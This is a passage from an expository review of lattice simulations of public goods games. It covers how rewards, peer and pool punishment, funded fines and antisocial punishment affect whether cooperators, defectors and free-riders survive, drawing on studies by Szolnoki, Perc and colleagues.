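Together, the phase diagrams for the three values of r give the following survivors as the reward increases, provided the cost is low:

| r | No reward | Small rewards | Larger rewards | Largest rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Defectors | Defectors and rewarders, then rewarders alone | All three | Cooperators and rewarders |
| 3.5 | Defectors | Defectors and rewarders | All three | Cooperators and rewarders |
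| 4.4 | Cooperators and defectors | Defectors and rewarders | All three | Cooperators and rewarders |

Defectors do better at r = 3.5 than at r = 2.0 in two respects, although one would expect them to do worse because contributions return more to the contributor. The phase with rewarders alone disappears, and all three strategies coexist over a larger range of rewards and costs. In the example that Szolnoki and Perc plot, the share of defectors rises to about 19% as the reward increases.

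They again explain this as a predator-prey relationship. A higher r helps both rewarders and unconditional cooperators, but more cooperators give defectors more players to exploit. At r = 3.5, cooperators still cannot survive against defectors without rewards.

However, the 19% overstates the effect of r because it comes from runs with a full cost of 0.05, while the corresponding curve for r = 2.0 used 0.01. A higher cost makes the defectors' return steeper. The larger three-strategy region is better evidence of the effect of r, because it appears in diagrams that cover many costs. All the transitions also occur at much smaller rewards at r = 3.5 than at r = 2.0, since contributors need less support.

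At r = 4.4, unconditional cooperators can survive beside defectors without any reward. A very small reward is enough for rewarders to displace these cooperators in an indirect territorial battle, so small rewards have the same effect here as punishment. As the reward rises further, unconditional cooperators return because they collect rewards at the rewarders' expense. The phase with all three strategies is smaller than at the lower values of r, and the share of defectors falls steadily as the reward grows. With a cost of 0.01, that share reaches zero only when the reward exceeds 0.58.

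At r = 2.0 and 3.5, unconditional cooperators would die out without rewarders, so wherever they survive, they depend on rewards that others pay for.

### Living off rewarders after the defectors have gone

Once the defectors disappear, peer punishers earn the same payoff as unconditional cooperators, but rewarders still give up part of their payoff to reward everyone around them. In a well-mixed population, unconditional cooperators then quickly replace the rewarders.

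Rewarders and unconditional cooperators coexist permanently on the lattice. Without defectors, their interaction resembles a two-player game in which a rewarder gives up a little so that others gain more, while an unconditional cooperator accepts the reward and gives nothing. Rewarders thus take the usual role of cooperators, with unconditional cooperators as the defectors. The biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that givers can survive in such a game on a lattice by forming clusters, and Szolnoki and Perc identify the same mechanism here.

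At r = 2.0, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.05, the payoffs explain why neither cooperators nor rewarders can eliminate the other. A lone cooperator among rewarders earns more than they do, and a lone rewarder among cooperators earns 4.75 while its neighbours earn 5.45. But along a straight border between solid areas of the two, rewarders earn more. Cooperators therefore keep appearing within the rewarders' territory, and rewarders keep retaking ground wherever cooperators form larger areas.

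In these simulations, unconditional cooperators survive as second-order free-riders in the strict sense. They earn more than the cooperators who pay rewards only while surrounded by them, and their share settles at a stable value rather than drifting as it does when they coexist with punishers.

### The same model under weak selection

Wang and colleagues applied their weak-selection theory of games on regular networks to the reward model. It confirms that a network makes the cycle possible. In a well-mixed population with r below the group size, defectors take over however large the reward is. On a network with k neighbours per player, they no longer can once

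β > k(k + 1)/3 × [c − rc/(k + 1)] + γ

Here c is the size of a contribution. Above this threshold, defectors replace cooperators, cooperators replace rewarders and rewarders replace defectors. The cycle is complete because cooperators beat rewarders when there are no defectors. Peer punishment doesn't produce such a cycle in the same theory, because cooperators and punishers tie when there are no defectors.

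With r = 2.0, four neighbours and a cost of 0.05, the threshold is 4.05, but in the simulations all three strategies coexisted at a reward of 0.9. When players respond strongly to payoffs, much smaller rewards are enough, because rewarders form tighter clusters.

The theory also has no phase in which unconditional cooperators and rewarders survive without defectors. Wang and colleagues explain that weak selection with pairwise comparison never favours players who give up payoff to benefit others, because the clusters are too loose. Stable coexistence of these two strategies therefore requires both a network and players who readily copy a more successful neighbour. Only simulations support this coexistence, whereas both the theory and the simulations produce the three-strategy cycle.

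### Rewarding only when defectors advance

The rewarders described so far pay every contributor in every round, including in areas that defectors never reach. This constant spending sustains unconditional cooperators. Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Evolutionary advantages of adaptive rewarding*, tested rewarders who pay only when defection is spreading nearby.

Each rewarder has an activity level that starts at zero. Whenever a defector converts another player, all remaining rewarders in the five groups that contain the converted player raise their activity by one. Every second round, all rewarders lower their activity by one until it reaches zero. In each group, a rewarder gives every contributor Δ/4 per level of activity and pays a fraction α of what she gives. With Δ = 2 and α = 0.4, for example, a rewarder at level one gives each contributor 0.5 and pays 0.2.

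At r = 2.0 and α = 0.1, steady rewarders eliminated defectors only in a very narrow range, where the reward was large enough to remove defectors but too small to support unconditional cooperators. Adaptive rewarders removed defectors at much smaller values of Δ, and unconditional cooperators never became established.

The values of Δ are not quite comparable, because several conversions in quick succession can raise an adaptive reward to a multiple of Δ, while a steady reward stays the same. The difference in which strategies survive is more informative. With adaptive rewards, nobody pays anything in the interior of the rewarders' territory, so an unconditional cooperator there earns exactly what the rewarders earn and has no advantage that would help her strategy spread. Without patches of unconditional cooperators, which defectors could easily invade, the cycle never starts.

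After the defectors die out, all rewards fall to zero and the two contributing strategies do equally well, as they do under punishment. Rewarders usually hold most of the lattice by then, so they are more likely to take over during the long random drift that follows. Szolnoki and Perc expect rare mutations to improve rewarders' chances further, as they do for punishers.

Unconditional cooperators can still survive adaptive rewarding in some conditions, which depend on r:

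- **r = 4.4.** If rewarding is expensive, rewarders die out and leave cooperators and defectors. With a small Δ, cheaper rewards let the rewarders displace the cooperators in an indirect battle: at Δ = 0.4, cooperators won when α was 0.9 and rewarders when it was 0.5. With a larger Δ there is an intermediate range of costs in which all three survive.
- **r = 3.5.** All three survive only if Δ is large and the cost is intermediate. Cooperators are then rare and live in small patches where defectors and rewarders meet.
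- **r = 2.0.** Szolnoki and Perc found no combination of Δ and α in the range they studied at which cooperators survived alongside the other two.

The strategies coexist without cyclic dominance. At r = 4.4, cooperators and defectors form mixed patches that look just like a lattice without rewarders, and these patches compete as a unit against the rewarders. As the cost of rewarding rises, the patches expand, but the ratio of cooperators to defectors inside them hardly changes. At r = 3.5, cooperators cannot survive alongside defectors without rewarders. They depend on rewarders paying out most where defectors are attacking. When the cost rises further, the unconditional cooperators die out before the rewarders do, even though they pay none of it, because the weakened rewarders no longer support them enough.

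Adaptive rewarding therefore helps cooperation as a whole but hurts unconditional cooperators. Under steady rewarding, they survived at low r because rewarders kept paying even when there were no defectors to fight, and adaptive rewarding removes this advantage.

### Why Szolnoki and Perc still prefer punishment

The 2012 study also compared adaptive rewarders with the adaptive punishers that the same two researchers had introduced earlier that year. The researchers simulated each against defectors, without unconditional cooperators, to find the smallest Δ that eliminated defection. Punishers needed a smaller Δ than rewarders when the cost was 40% of the incentive in both cases.

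The snapshots at r = 2.0 and Δ = 2 suggest a reason. Rewarders advanced quickly, and some had crossed the defectors' half of the lattice before the punishers had moved noticeably. But the rewarders left a ragged border with many defectors in the gaps, and the two still coexisted after 6,000 steps. Punishers advanced slowly in a closed front and eventually eliminated the defectors.

The difference follows from who bears the cost. A punisher among defectors has to fine all of them, so she does badly unless others advance with her. A rewarder there has few contributors to reward, and two or three rewarders together can support one another far from the main cluster. These small groups gain territory, but they expose more contributors to exploitation by defectors than a compact cluster would, and so make less effective use of network reciprocity.

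The 2010 paper similarly concluded that, when incentives are steady, a reward must be worth much more relative to its cost to work as well as punishment, because rewarders continue to pay after defection has ended. In the 2012 paper, Szolnoki and Perc suggested that their comparison may help explain why societies maintain order through laws that punish rather than laws that reward.

The size of Δ is limited evidence for that conclusion. The comparison used a single ratio of cost to incentive and recorded only whether defectors disappeared, not what players earned. Earnings matter because a fine reduces the total payoff, while a reward that costs 40% of its value increases it. The comparison also could not test second-order free-riding, because every contributor in these runs was an enforcer.

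## Lattice simulations of pool punishment

Pool punishers, like rewarders, keep giving up part of their payoff when no defectors are left. In a well-mixed population where everyone must take part in the game, only defectors remain in the long run. On a lattice, pool punishers can survive, and they coexist with unconditional cooperators and defectors over a wide range of fines.

### One punisher per group is enough

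In the 2011 model of Szolnoki and colleagues, the payoffs in each group of five are:

- unconditional cooperator: r × contributors/5 − 1
- pool punisher: the cooperator's payoff − γ
- defector: r × contributors/5, minus β if the group contains at least one pool punisher

A pool punisher pays the fee in all five of her groups, whoever her neighbours are. A second pool punisher in a group doesn't raise the fine on defectors, whereas each additional peer punisher does. If a cooperator replaces one of several pool punishers in a group, the defectors there still pay the full fine, and the cooperator doesn't pay the fee.

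The survivors change as follows when the fine rises:

| r | Fee | Survivors, from small to large fines |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.01 | Defectors; defectors and punishers; punishers; all three |
| 2.0 | Above 0.212 | Defectors; punishers; all three |
| 3.5 | 0.01 | Defectors; defectors and punishers; all three |
| 3.8 | 0.05 | Cooperators and defectors; defectors and punishers; all three |
| 3.8 | 0.1 | Cooperators and defectors; defectors and punishers; all three; cooperators and defectors |

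When r is below the group size, the weak-selection theory of Wang and colleagues predicts only two of these outcomes, either defectors alone or all three strategies in a cycle. The other outcomes appear only in simulations.

At r = 2.0, punishers that coexist with defectors form compact clusters, as cooperators do at higher r. The range of fines that allows this coexistence narrows as the fee rises and disappears at a fee of 0.212. Above that fee, the lattice changes abruptly from all defectors to all punishers as the fine increases.

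The fine that punishers need to beat defectors also rises with the fee, by about 0.125 for every 0.1. This ratio follows from the payoffs along a straight border between the two strategies. A punisher on the border pays the fee in five groups, but the defector facing her pays the fine in only four, because his fifth group contains no punisher. Raising the fee by 0.1 therefore costs the punisher 0.5, and the fine must rise by 0.125 to cost the defector the same amount.

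The phase with punishers alone is less secure under pool punishment than under peer punishment. Rare mutation helps peer punishers displace unconditional cooperators, but it endangers pool punishers. Even when there are no defectors, a new unconditional cooperator among pool punishers earns 5γ more than a punisher would in the same position. If such cooperators keep appearing, the descendants of one should eventually replace the punishers, and defectors can then invade. The extinction of unconditional cooperators in this phase therefore depends on the absence of mutation.

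At r = 3.8, unconditional cooperators can survive without punishers, though defectors outnumber them about two to one. With a fee of 0.05 or 0.1, a moderate fine lets punishers abruptly displace the unconditional cooperators in an indirect territorial battle. But no combination of fee and fine in the phase diagram eliminates defectors, whereas under peer punishment a large enough fine always did. Defection is lowest just before the fine becomes large enough for unconditional cooperators to return. With a fee of 0.1, raising the fine further eliminates the punishers and leaves the lattice as it would be without them.

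### Why large fines bring unconditional cooperators back

A larger fine β protects cooperators next to punishers as well as the punishers themselves, although only the punishers pay for it. Under costly peer punishment, such cooperators formed layers one player thick between punishers and defectors. At r = 2.0, a defector facing such a layer shares one group with a punisher and earns 2.8 − β, while the cooperator opposite earns 2.2 and pays no fee. The cooperator therefore earns more than the defector once β exceeds 0.6, and at β = 2 the defector earns only 0.8.

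Cooperators can therefore last long enough to spread into the punishers' territory, and the three strategies replace one another in the same kind of cycle as with rewarders.

The simple formula for the reward cycle shows why larger fines make punishers less common. In the earlier example, with punishers in place of rewarders, doubling the rate at which they replace defectors lowers their own share from 44% to 33% and raises the cooperators' share from 33% to 50%, because punishers who spread faster mostly create more territory for cooperators to take over.

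In the simulations at r = 2.0, the share of punishers likewise falls steadily as the fine rises within the three-strategy phase. A higher fee makes punishers more common, because weaker punishment leaves fewer cooperators to replace them.

Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2023), in *Supporting punishment via taxation in a structured population*, found a similar effect when they lowered r. A lower r helps defectors directly, but in their three-strategy phase it raised the share of punishers, who replace defectors.

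### A cycle that includes an alliance

In part of the three-strategy region, fines are too small for punishers to clear their own territory of defectors. The two live there together, with defectors in the gaps between clusters of punishers. Szolnoki and colleagues found that this mixture can take the punishers' place in the cycle:

- defectors replace cooperators
- cooperators replace the mixture of defectors and punishers
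- the mixture replaces areas of defectors alone

One of their snapshots shows this at r = 3.5 with a fee of 0.2 and a fine of 0.5. Defectors appear in the cycle twice, once on their own and once in an alliance with the players who fine them. If the fine rises, defectors can no longer survive among the punishers, and the ordinary cycle takes over. The change is so gradual that it isn't visible in the overall shares of the strategies, so the researchers had to compare the patterns on the lattice.

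The alliance matters for unconditional cooperators because it lets them survive at smaller fines than the ordinary cycle would. At r = 3.5 and a fee of 0.4, the two cycles occupy separate ranges:

1. Defectors survive alone at the smallest fines, and then with punishers.
2. Between 0.607 and 0.660, all three strategies survive in the cycle with the alliance.
3. At somewhat larger fines, defectors and punishers again survive without cooperators.
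4. In a range that ends at 1.30, either defectors or punishers take over the whole lattice.
5. Above 1.30, all three survive in the ordinary cycle.

In the fourth range, the strategies' shares swing more and more widely until one strategy dies out. As in the reward cycle, punishers win if cooperators die out first, and defectors win if punishers die out first.

Just above 1.30, cooperators barely survive. Nearly all players are defectors, with scattered islands of cooperators and punishers. Most islands of cooperators shrink and vanish, but one that touches a growing island of punishers quickly takes it over. Defectors then break the enlarged island into fragments, a few of which reach other punishers before vanishing.

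### Fines that apply everywhere

Perc's 2012 model also uses the square lattice and K = 0.5, but makes every defector pay the fine, with or without a punisher nearby. Unconditional cooperators pay a fine too, for not supporting the fund. Theirs is a fraction δ of the defector's fine, since they do at least contribute to the common pot. Perc uses β for the cost and γ for the fine. With the letters exchanged to match the rest of the text, the payoffs in each group are:

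- pool punisher: r × contributors/5 − 1 − γ/5
- unconditional cooperator: r × contributors/5 − 1 − δβ/5
- defector: r × contributors/5 − β/5

A punisher therefore pays γ in total over five groups. A γ of 1 equals a fee of 0.2 per group in the 2011 model.

A punisher and a cooperator in the same place receive the same amount from the common pots. Their payoffs differ only because the punisher loses the punishment cost γ, while the cooperator loses a fraction δ of the defector's fine β. Punishers therefore do better exactly when δβ exceeds γ. With γ = 1, this requires β above 2.0 if cooperators are fined half as much as defectors, or above 1.0 if they are fined the same amount.

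Perc ran the model at r = 4.0 on either side of the first threshold. With a fine of 1.99, cooperators replaced the punishers, and with 2.01, punishers replaced the cooperators. The two runs looked alike after 100 steps, had begun to diverge by 1,000, and had reached their final states by 10,000. The payoff difference between a punisher and a cooperator in the same place was 0.005. A player who compared two such payoffs would have copied the higher one about 50.25% of the time, but this advantage applied everywhere and always favored the same strategy within a run.

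Defectors survived in both runs, probably in similar numbers. With a fine of about 2, over five groups, contributing costs a player of either kind about 4 more than defecting, instead of the usual 5. This has roughly the same effect as raising r from 4.0 to 5.0 in a game without incentives. The threshold determines which contributors survive but hardly affects their number.

In the run at 1.99, defectors still pay the full fine and cooperators pay half of it, even though no punishers remain. These fines should let unconditional cooperators survive down to about r = 3.0 rather than 3.74. Perc notes that larger fines lower this threshold when δ is 0.5. The fines work like those of an outside institution that needs no funding, so the cooperators are not free-riding on punishers.

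### When the fund balances

Perc checks separately whether the punishers' payments would cover the fines. Imposing a fine costs the fund as much as the free-rider loses, so

balance = γ × punishers − β × (defectors + δ × unconditional cooperators)

where each strategy stands for its share of the lattice. Perc calls punishment *sustainable* if the balance is zero or positive. If punishers survive but the balance is negative, he calls it conditionally sustainable, on the grounds that the institution might borrow money or find support elsewhere. The balance has no effect on the simulation, which imposes the fines even when the fund is in deficit.

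Perc reports that the fund can balance with up to half the lattice defecting, but that even a minute fraction of unconditional cooperators makes this impossible. The limit of a half follows from the formula. With no unconditional cooperators, the fund balances as long as defectors make up no more than γ/(γ + β) of the lattice. Punishers displace cooperators only if δβ exceeds γ, and δ is at most 1, so the fine β must exceed the cost γ. The limit is therefore just under a half when the fine barely exceeds the cost, and a third when the fine is twice the cost.

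Perc gives a limit of one half for r = 3.4, but the formula suggests a lower one. At that r, punishers need a fine of about 1.45 to survive against defectors, so the defectors' share can be at most about 40% if the fund is to balance.

Each unconditional cooperator costs the fund δβ, which is no more than the β that a defector costs, although the second claim could suggest otherwise. Cooperators rule out a balanced fund because they cannot coexist with punishers in the model. Wherever cooperators survive, the punishers have died out and nobody pays into the fund. Perc acknowledges that this all-or-nothing outcome follows from the simplifying assumption that fines apply everywhere.

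### Why one model needs a second-order fine

In the 2011 model, pool punishers survive even though unconditional cooperators pay no fine. Perc concludes that pool punishment on a lattice is sustainable only if unconditional cooperators are fined. The results differ because the two models fine different players.

When only groups with a punisher impose fines, cooperators who replace the punishers around them lose their protection. Defectors then invade, though punishers elsewhere can retake the area. When fines apply everywhere, cooperators stay protected even after replacing every punisher. Without a second-order fine, a cooperator would earn γ more than a punisher in any position, and the punishers would die out. Perc's punishers therefore need the second-order fine to survive as well as to balance the fund.

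Perc credits spatial structure with resolving the second-order free-rider problem. Yet a direct comparison of payoffs in a well-mixed population gives the threshold δβ = γ, which Perc notes the simulations match closely. The lattice helps both kinds of contributors against defectors, but it is the fine that eliminates cooperators.

The two studies also differ in their standards for success. Szolnoki and colleagues asked whether punishers survive, not whether their fees cover the fines they impose. With a fee of 0.1 and a fine of 0.79, in a group of one punisher and four defectors, the punisher pays 0.1 into the fund and the defectors lose a total of 3.16. By Perc's accounting, that group's fund would have a large deficit.

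### Funds with limited money

Salahshour (2021), in *Evolution of prosocial punishment in unstructured and structured populations*, objects that in earlier models the same payment produces more total fines when there are more defectors. In his model, total fines equal the punishers' payments multiplied by a factor. Part of this total is used to fine defectors and the rest to fine cooperators who do not pay for punishment. Defectors can also run their own fund to fine contributors.

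In a well-mixed population, punishment failed to establish itself if the fund spent too little on fining unconditional cooperators, or if it spent nearly all its money on them, since defectors then paid almost nothing. Salahshour found similar phases on a 200 × 200 lattice with groups of nine. If the fund returned unused money to the punishers, they could succeed in a well-mixed population without fining cooperators. The refund rewards punishers when there is nobody to punish, which is when the fee puts them at the greatest disadvantage.

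Even where punishers eventually lost, including them in the initial mixture allowed unconditional cooperators to establish themselves at a lower r than they could without punishers. In one run at r = 4, punishers first eliminated most of the defectors. Small blocks of unconditional cooperators then formed among the punishers and gradually took over, and defectors returned in narrow bands inside the cooperators' territory. Mutation was fairly common, at one in a thousand for each trait, so a strategy that died out could return. This makes the small lattice less of a problem than it would be without mutation.

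In *Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment*, Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2014) made the punishers in each group split a cost equal to the group's total fines. A lone punisher facing four defectors therefore paid four times the fine. At r = 3.6 and a fine of 1, a mixture of permanent punishers and unconditional cooperators lost to defectors. The cooperators briefly gained ground near punishers, then became separated from them and lost it.

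When all cooperators instead took turns punishing, or punished at random half the time, they eliminated the defectors. In another set of runs with random punishment, cooperators who were not punishing at that moment took over most of the sites that defectors lost. Sharing punishment this way preserves cooperation but leaves no unconditional cooperators, because every cooperator punishes some of the time.

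A tax spreads the cost of punishment even more widely. In the model of Lee and colleagues, all five members of a group pay a tax T, and the group's punishers share the proceeds equally. Each punisher bears a fixed cost, as in pool punishment, but the fines they impose add up. With T = 0.3 and a cost of 1, a lone punisher receives 1.5, which is 0.5 more than the cost, while two punishers receive 0.75 each, which is 0.25 less than the cost.

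Punishing is therefore profitable only where punishers are scarce, which helps explain why they can coexist with unconditional cooperators after the defectors have died out. In the runs at r = 3.6, large fines led to this coexistence, while smaller fines kept all three strategies in a cycle. When the tax exceeded the cost of punishing, punishers generally took over, because the tax then covers the cost even in a group where everyone punishes. The surviving cooperators are only partial free-riders, since they pay the tax too.

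### Peer punishers against pool punishers

Later in 2011, Szolnoki and colleagues put pool and peer punishers on one lattice with unconditional cooperators and defectors. Pool punishers paid γ per group and triggered a fine of β, as before. In the "hard" version of peer punishment, a peer punisher paid γ for each defector in the group and took β from each. In the "weak" version, both amounts were a quarter as large.

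Pool punishers died out against hard peer punishers at r = 2.0, 3.5 and 3.8. A pool punisher pays less than a peer punisher in any group with two or more defectors, but additional pool punishers do not increase a defector's fine. Four hard peer punishers take 4β from a defector, while four pool punishers take only β. In addition, peer punishers pay almost nothing once defectors are rare.

A weak peer punisher never pays more than a pool punisher, and pays as much only when all four co-players defect. One might expect her to do better still, especially as she also benefits from the pool punishers' fines. Yet this is the version in which pool punishers can survive. At r = 3.8 they do so only if the fee is below 0.0253. With a fee of 0.005, the survivors change as follows when the fine rises:

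1. cooperators and defectors
2. defectors and peer punishers
3. defectors and pool punishers
4. defectors and both kinds of punisher
5. defectors and peer punishers
6. peer punishers

At smaller fines, the three kinds of contributor form separate islands among the defectors and compete indirectly. Over a range of these fines, pool punishers displace unconditional cooperators and peer punishers. As the fine rises, defectors become rarer and the islands merge, so peer and pool punishers meet directly. Peer punishers then win because they have few defectors to fine and so pay little, while pool punishers still pay the full fee. At r = 3.5 the pattern is similar, except that only defectors survive at the smallest fines.

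At r = 2.0, weak peer punishers die out when fines are small, leaving the phases already described for pool punishment, including the cycles with unconditional cooperators. At some larger fines, a different cycle appears in which defectors replace peer punishers, peer punishers replace pool punishers, and pool punishers replace defectors. Peer punishers fill the role that unconditional cooperators have in the other cycles, because they also don't contribute to the punishment fund.

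The researchers tested the two cycles against each other at a fine of 0.7 and a fee of 0.025. They let each cycle develop in its own part of the lattice, then removed the barrier between them. The cycle with peer punishers took over, and the unconditional cooperators died out. In another part of the phase diagram all four strategies coexisted, but in the runs at a fine of 0.8 unconditional cooperators made up less than 10% of the players.

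The two kinds of punishment can also undermine each other. With a fee of 0.1, as the fine rises from 0.8, the cycle that includes unconditional cooperators gives way to a phase with all four strategies, and then abruptly to defectors alone. In this last range, a large enough block of pool punishers could still drive out the defectors. But a single unconditional cooperator or weak peer punisher inside the block would spread because it avoids the fee, and defectors would then replace its descendants.

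Above a fine of 0.978, peer punishers can beat defectors on their own and take over the lattice. When only pool punishers punish, unconditional cooperators and defectors survive at large fines, with r = 2.0 and the same fee. Adding even weak peer punishers eliminates both, although the last cooperators may disappear only through drift or rare mutation.

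## Simulations that combine incentives or turn them against cooperators

In most of the simulations described so far, each enforcer either punishes or rewards, and the incentives favour contributing. Szolnoki and Perc dropped these restrictions in three further studies, where contributors could use both incentives, defectors could fine contributors, or defectors could reward one another.

### Paying for both punishment and rewards

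Szolnoki and Perc (2013), in *Correlation of positive and negative reciprocity fails to confer an evolutionary advantage*, put defectors on the standard lattice with three kinds of enforcer. Punishers fine defectors, rewarders reward contributors, and *combined enforcers* do both. The full fine and the full reward are both β, and each has a full cost of γ.

The study tested *strong reciprocity*, the hypothesis that people who punish unfair behavior also tend to reward cooperation. Experiments and German household survey data had not found that link, and Szolnoki and Perc wanted to know whether doing both gives players any evolutionary advantage.

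At r = 4.5 it gave almost none. As β rises, the survivors are first defectors alone, then defectors and punishers, then punishers alone. Rewarders and combined enforcers survive alongside punishers only if β is large and the cost is negligible. At costs around a thousandth of β, up to seven successive transitions occur as β rises. In one, combined enforcers abruptly replace punishers because they do slightly better against defectors. This is another indirect territorial battle, but it occurs over a range too narrow to see on the full phase diagram.

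Combined enforcers do better at r = 2.5. With a cost of 0.05, the survivors change as follows when β rises:

1. defectors
2. defectors and combined enforcers, in a very narrow range
3. defectors, punishers and combined enforcers
4. punishers

In the third phase, defectors replace punishers, punishers replace combined enforcers, and combined enforcers replace defectors. This cycle also occurs at β = 0.55 and γ = 0.1, and the payoffs there show how it works. On a straight border, a punisher earns 1.29 more than the defector facing her, a rewarder 1.96 more, and a combined enforcer 2.75 more, because she receives rewards from her own side while fining the defectors. In the simulation, islands of punishers or rewarders surrounded by defectors shrank, while an island of combined enforcers grew.

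But combined enforcers are easy to exploit. They punish every defector and reward every contributor, so they pay the full γ in every group. The punishers in this study are second-order free-riders on rewards, because they collect the same rewards without paying for any. A lone punisher among combined enforcers earns 0.78 more than each of its neighbours, the same advantage an unconditional cooperator would have there.

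If the cost rises above 0.124 at β = 0.55, the swings in the cycle grow until one strategy dies out, even on very large lattices. Combined enforcers take over if the punishers die out first, and defectors take over if the combined enforcers die out first.

Szolnoki and Perc also tried giving rewards only to players who reward others. Rewarding then outperformed punishment when the rewards were large and giving them reduced the rewarder's payoff only slightly. Players who both rewarded and punished still gained no notable advantage, and generally survived only where players who just rewarded could survive too.

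### What the missing cooperators would change

Szolnoki and Perc deliberately left out unconditional cooperators to avoid second-order free-riding and compare the enforcers with one another. The study therefore cannot show whether unconditional cooperators survive when enforcers use both incentives, or whether the phases it found would last if such cooperators were present.

Adding unconditional cooperators would clearly change some of the phases at r = 4.5. Where fines are small and costs are high, only defectors survive, because every contributing strategy in the model bears the cost of an incentive. Unconditional cooperators bear no such cost and can survive beside defectors at this r, so the two should coexist there.

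The cycle at r = 2.5 is also in doubt. An unconditional cooperator could exploit combined enforcers just as a punisher does, while avoiding the cost of fining nearby defectors. Such cooperators would probably compete with punishers for their place in the cycle, much as they exploit rewarders in the simpler reward model, but only a simulation could show whether they would succeed.

The result fits the failure to find strong reciprocity in people, but it only weakly supports an evolutionary explanation, since real populations presumably include people who contribute but neither reward nor punish. Defectors die out when fines are large enough relative to the cost of imposing them. Otherwise they survive, either alone or with enforcers.

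### When defectors fine contributors

In experiments, some people punish those who contribute, which researchers call *antisocial punishment*. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2017) added this behavior to the lattice model. Its antisocial punishers never contribute, and they fine both unconditional cooperators and punishers, whereas the "immoralists" of the 2010 papers fined other defectors. Punishers fine all defectors, including antisocial punishers. The full fine β and full cost γ are the same for both sides.

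At r = 3.8, antisocial punishment has little effect, and the phases follow the same order as without it. With a full cost of 0.4, punishers replace unconditional cooperators at a fine of 0.229 and eliminate the defectors at 0.361. Antisocial punishers survive only in a tiny region where the cost of punishment is very low. At a cost of 0.02, for example, they replace ordinary defectors at a fine of 0.284 and coexist with punishers over a narrow range.

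At r = 3.0, contributors need punishment to survive, and antisocial punishment can cancel its effect. When the lattice contained only punishers and antisocial punishers, the punishers died out at every fine and cost. The payoffs along a straight border between the two suggest why. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.3, a player on either side receives seven fines and bears the cost of imposing seven, so the punisher's lead is 1.6, the same as it would be if nobody punished.

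Yet when all four strategies were present, punishers could take over the whole lattice. Ordinary defectors made the difference.

### A protective layer of defectors

In a run with β = 0.8 and γ = 0.36, both kinds of contributor declined quickly from a random start. Ordinary defectors and antisocial punishers, who earn the same when there is nobody to exploit or fine, soon filled nearly the whole lattice of side 800. One small cluster of punishing contributors survived because it happened to lie in an area of ordinary defectors. The cluster grew, always surrounded by a thin layer of these defectors, and after 6,000 steps only punishing contributors were left.

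The border payoffs at the slightly lower cost of 0.3 show what the layer does:

| Players facing the punishers | Punisher on the border | Player opposite | Punisher's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antisocial punishers | 3.88 | 2.28 | 1.60 |
| One layer of defectors, then antisocial punishers | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 |
| Defectors only | 5.28 | 2.80 | 2.48 |

A layer of defectors only one player thick protects a punisher from six of the seven fines, because antisocial punishers are then in only one of her groups. The layer also survives contact with the antisocial punishers behind it. A defector next to the punishers earns 2.80, while an antisocial punisher in the same place would earn 2.28 because fining them lowers its payoff. The defectors therefore spread outward into the antisocial punishers' territory, and the punishers advance behind them. Once the antisocial punishers are gone, the defectors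 have nowhere left to spread and the punishers replace them.

Second-order free-riding usually weakens the enforcement of cooperation, but here it weakens the enforcement of defection. Szolnoki and Perc tested this explanation by placing two blocks of punishers among antisocial punishers: a large block, and a small one with a layer of defectors. The large block shrank, while the small one grew and eventually filled the lattice.

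The mechanism works better when punishment is fairly expensive. If fining costs almost nothing, ordinary defectors save little by not doing it, so they advance slowly against antisocial punishers. At a fine of 0.52 and a cost of 0.065, the two kinds of defector and the punishers coexisted in a cycle:

- antisocial punishers replace punishers
- punishers replace ordinary defectors
- ordinary defectors replace antisocial punishers, but only near punishers

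Raising the cost speeds up the last of these replacements. As in the reward cycle, this indirectly helps the strategy that replaces ordinary defectors, so punishers can eventually take over. Lowering the cost can leave antisocial punishers as the only strategy on the lattice. But if the cost is too high relative to the fine, all contributors die out, and the two kinds of defector drift until one disappears.

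The cluster of punishers that eventually won could easily have died out on a smaller lattice. Ordinary defectors can also be extremely rare in the cycle. Szolnoki and Perc used lattices of side 5,400 to measure the shares, and near some boundaries even a side of 6,000 was too small for a random start. A different rule for updating strategies produced the same outcome more slowly.

Unconditional cooperators gain nothing from the protective layer. At r = 3.0 they die out in every phase, as they would without punishment, and at r = 3.8 punishers displace them once fines are large enough. Defectors survive at r = 3.8 when fines are small or moderate. At r = 3.0 they survive as part of the cycle, take over, or die out after helping the punishers win.

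### Does any local structure help?

The protective layer depends on lasting borders. In *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations*, Powers, Taylor and Bryson (2012) studied the same four strategies in groups that form at random, reproduce and then disperse. In their main example, a contribution costs 0.1 and produces a total benefit of 0.9, so a contributor's own share of the benefit exceeds the cost in groups smaller than nine.

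When groups dispersed after every generation, the largest groups in which cooperation evolved depended on who could punish:

| Punishers present at the start | Cooperation evolved in groups smaller than |
|---|---|
| Antisocial only | 7 |
| Both kinds | 9 |
| Contributing only | 14 |

When punishers and antisocial punishers were both present, their effects cancelled out, giving the same result as no punishment. Antisocial punishment did more damage when groups stayed together for several generations. Under the model's payoffs, punishers do better than ordinary defectors if they make up more than a third of a group, but to do better than antisocial punishers they need to make up more than 58%, and fewer groups start with that many.

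Unconditional cooperators fared better than on the lattice. In the runs without antisocial punishers, they coexisted stably with punishers in groups too large for cooperation to evolve on its own, even though mutation kept introducing defectors. Groups with many defectors grew more slowly and sent out fewer migrants, which protected both unconditional cooperators and punishers.

Salahshour found a more mixed effect of space when each side paid into its own punishment fund. On his lattice, punishing contributors replaced antisocial punishers at a much lower r than in a well-mixed population. But over much of the parameter range, either kind of punishment had to be more effective to become established on the lattice than in a well-mixed population. Where punishment was too weak, ordinary defectors dominated at low r and unconditional cooperators at high r.

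So cooperators on a lattice can overcome antisocial punishment, but local interaction alone does not guarantee that they will. García and Traulsen (2019), in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, likewise found that antisocial punishment can undermine cooperation when the punishers coordinate.

### When defectors reward one another

Defectors can also set up a reward fund that pays only defectors. Cooperation can withstand such funds only if defectors' coalitions do worse than contributors', as dos Santos (2015) concluded in *The evolution of anti-social rewarding and its countermeasures in public goods games*. This could happen if contributors were better at rewarding, or if rewards had to come from the public good.

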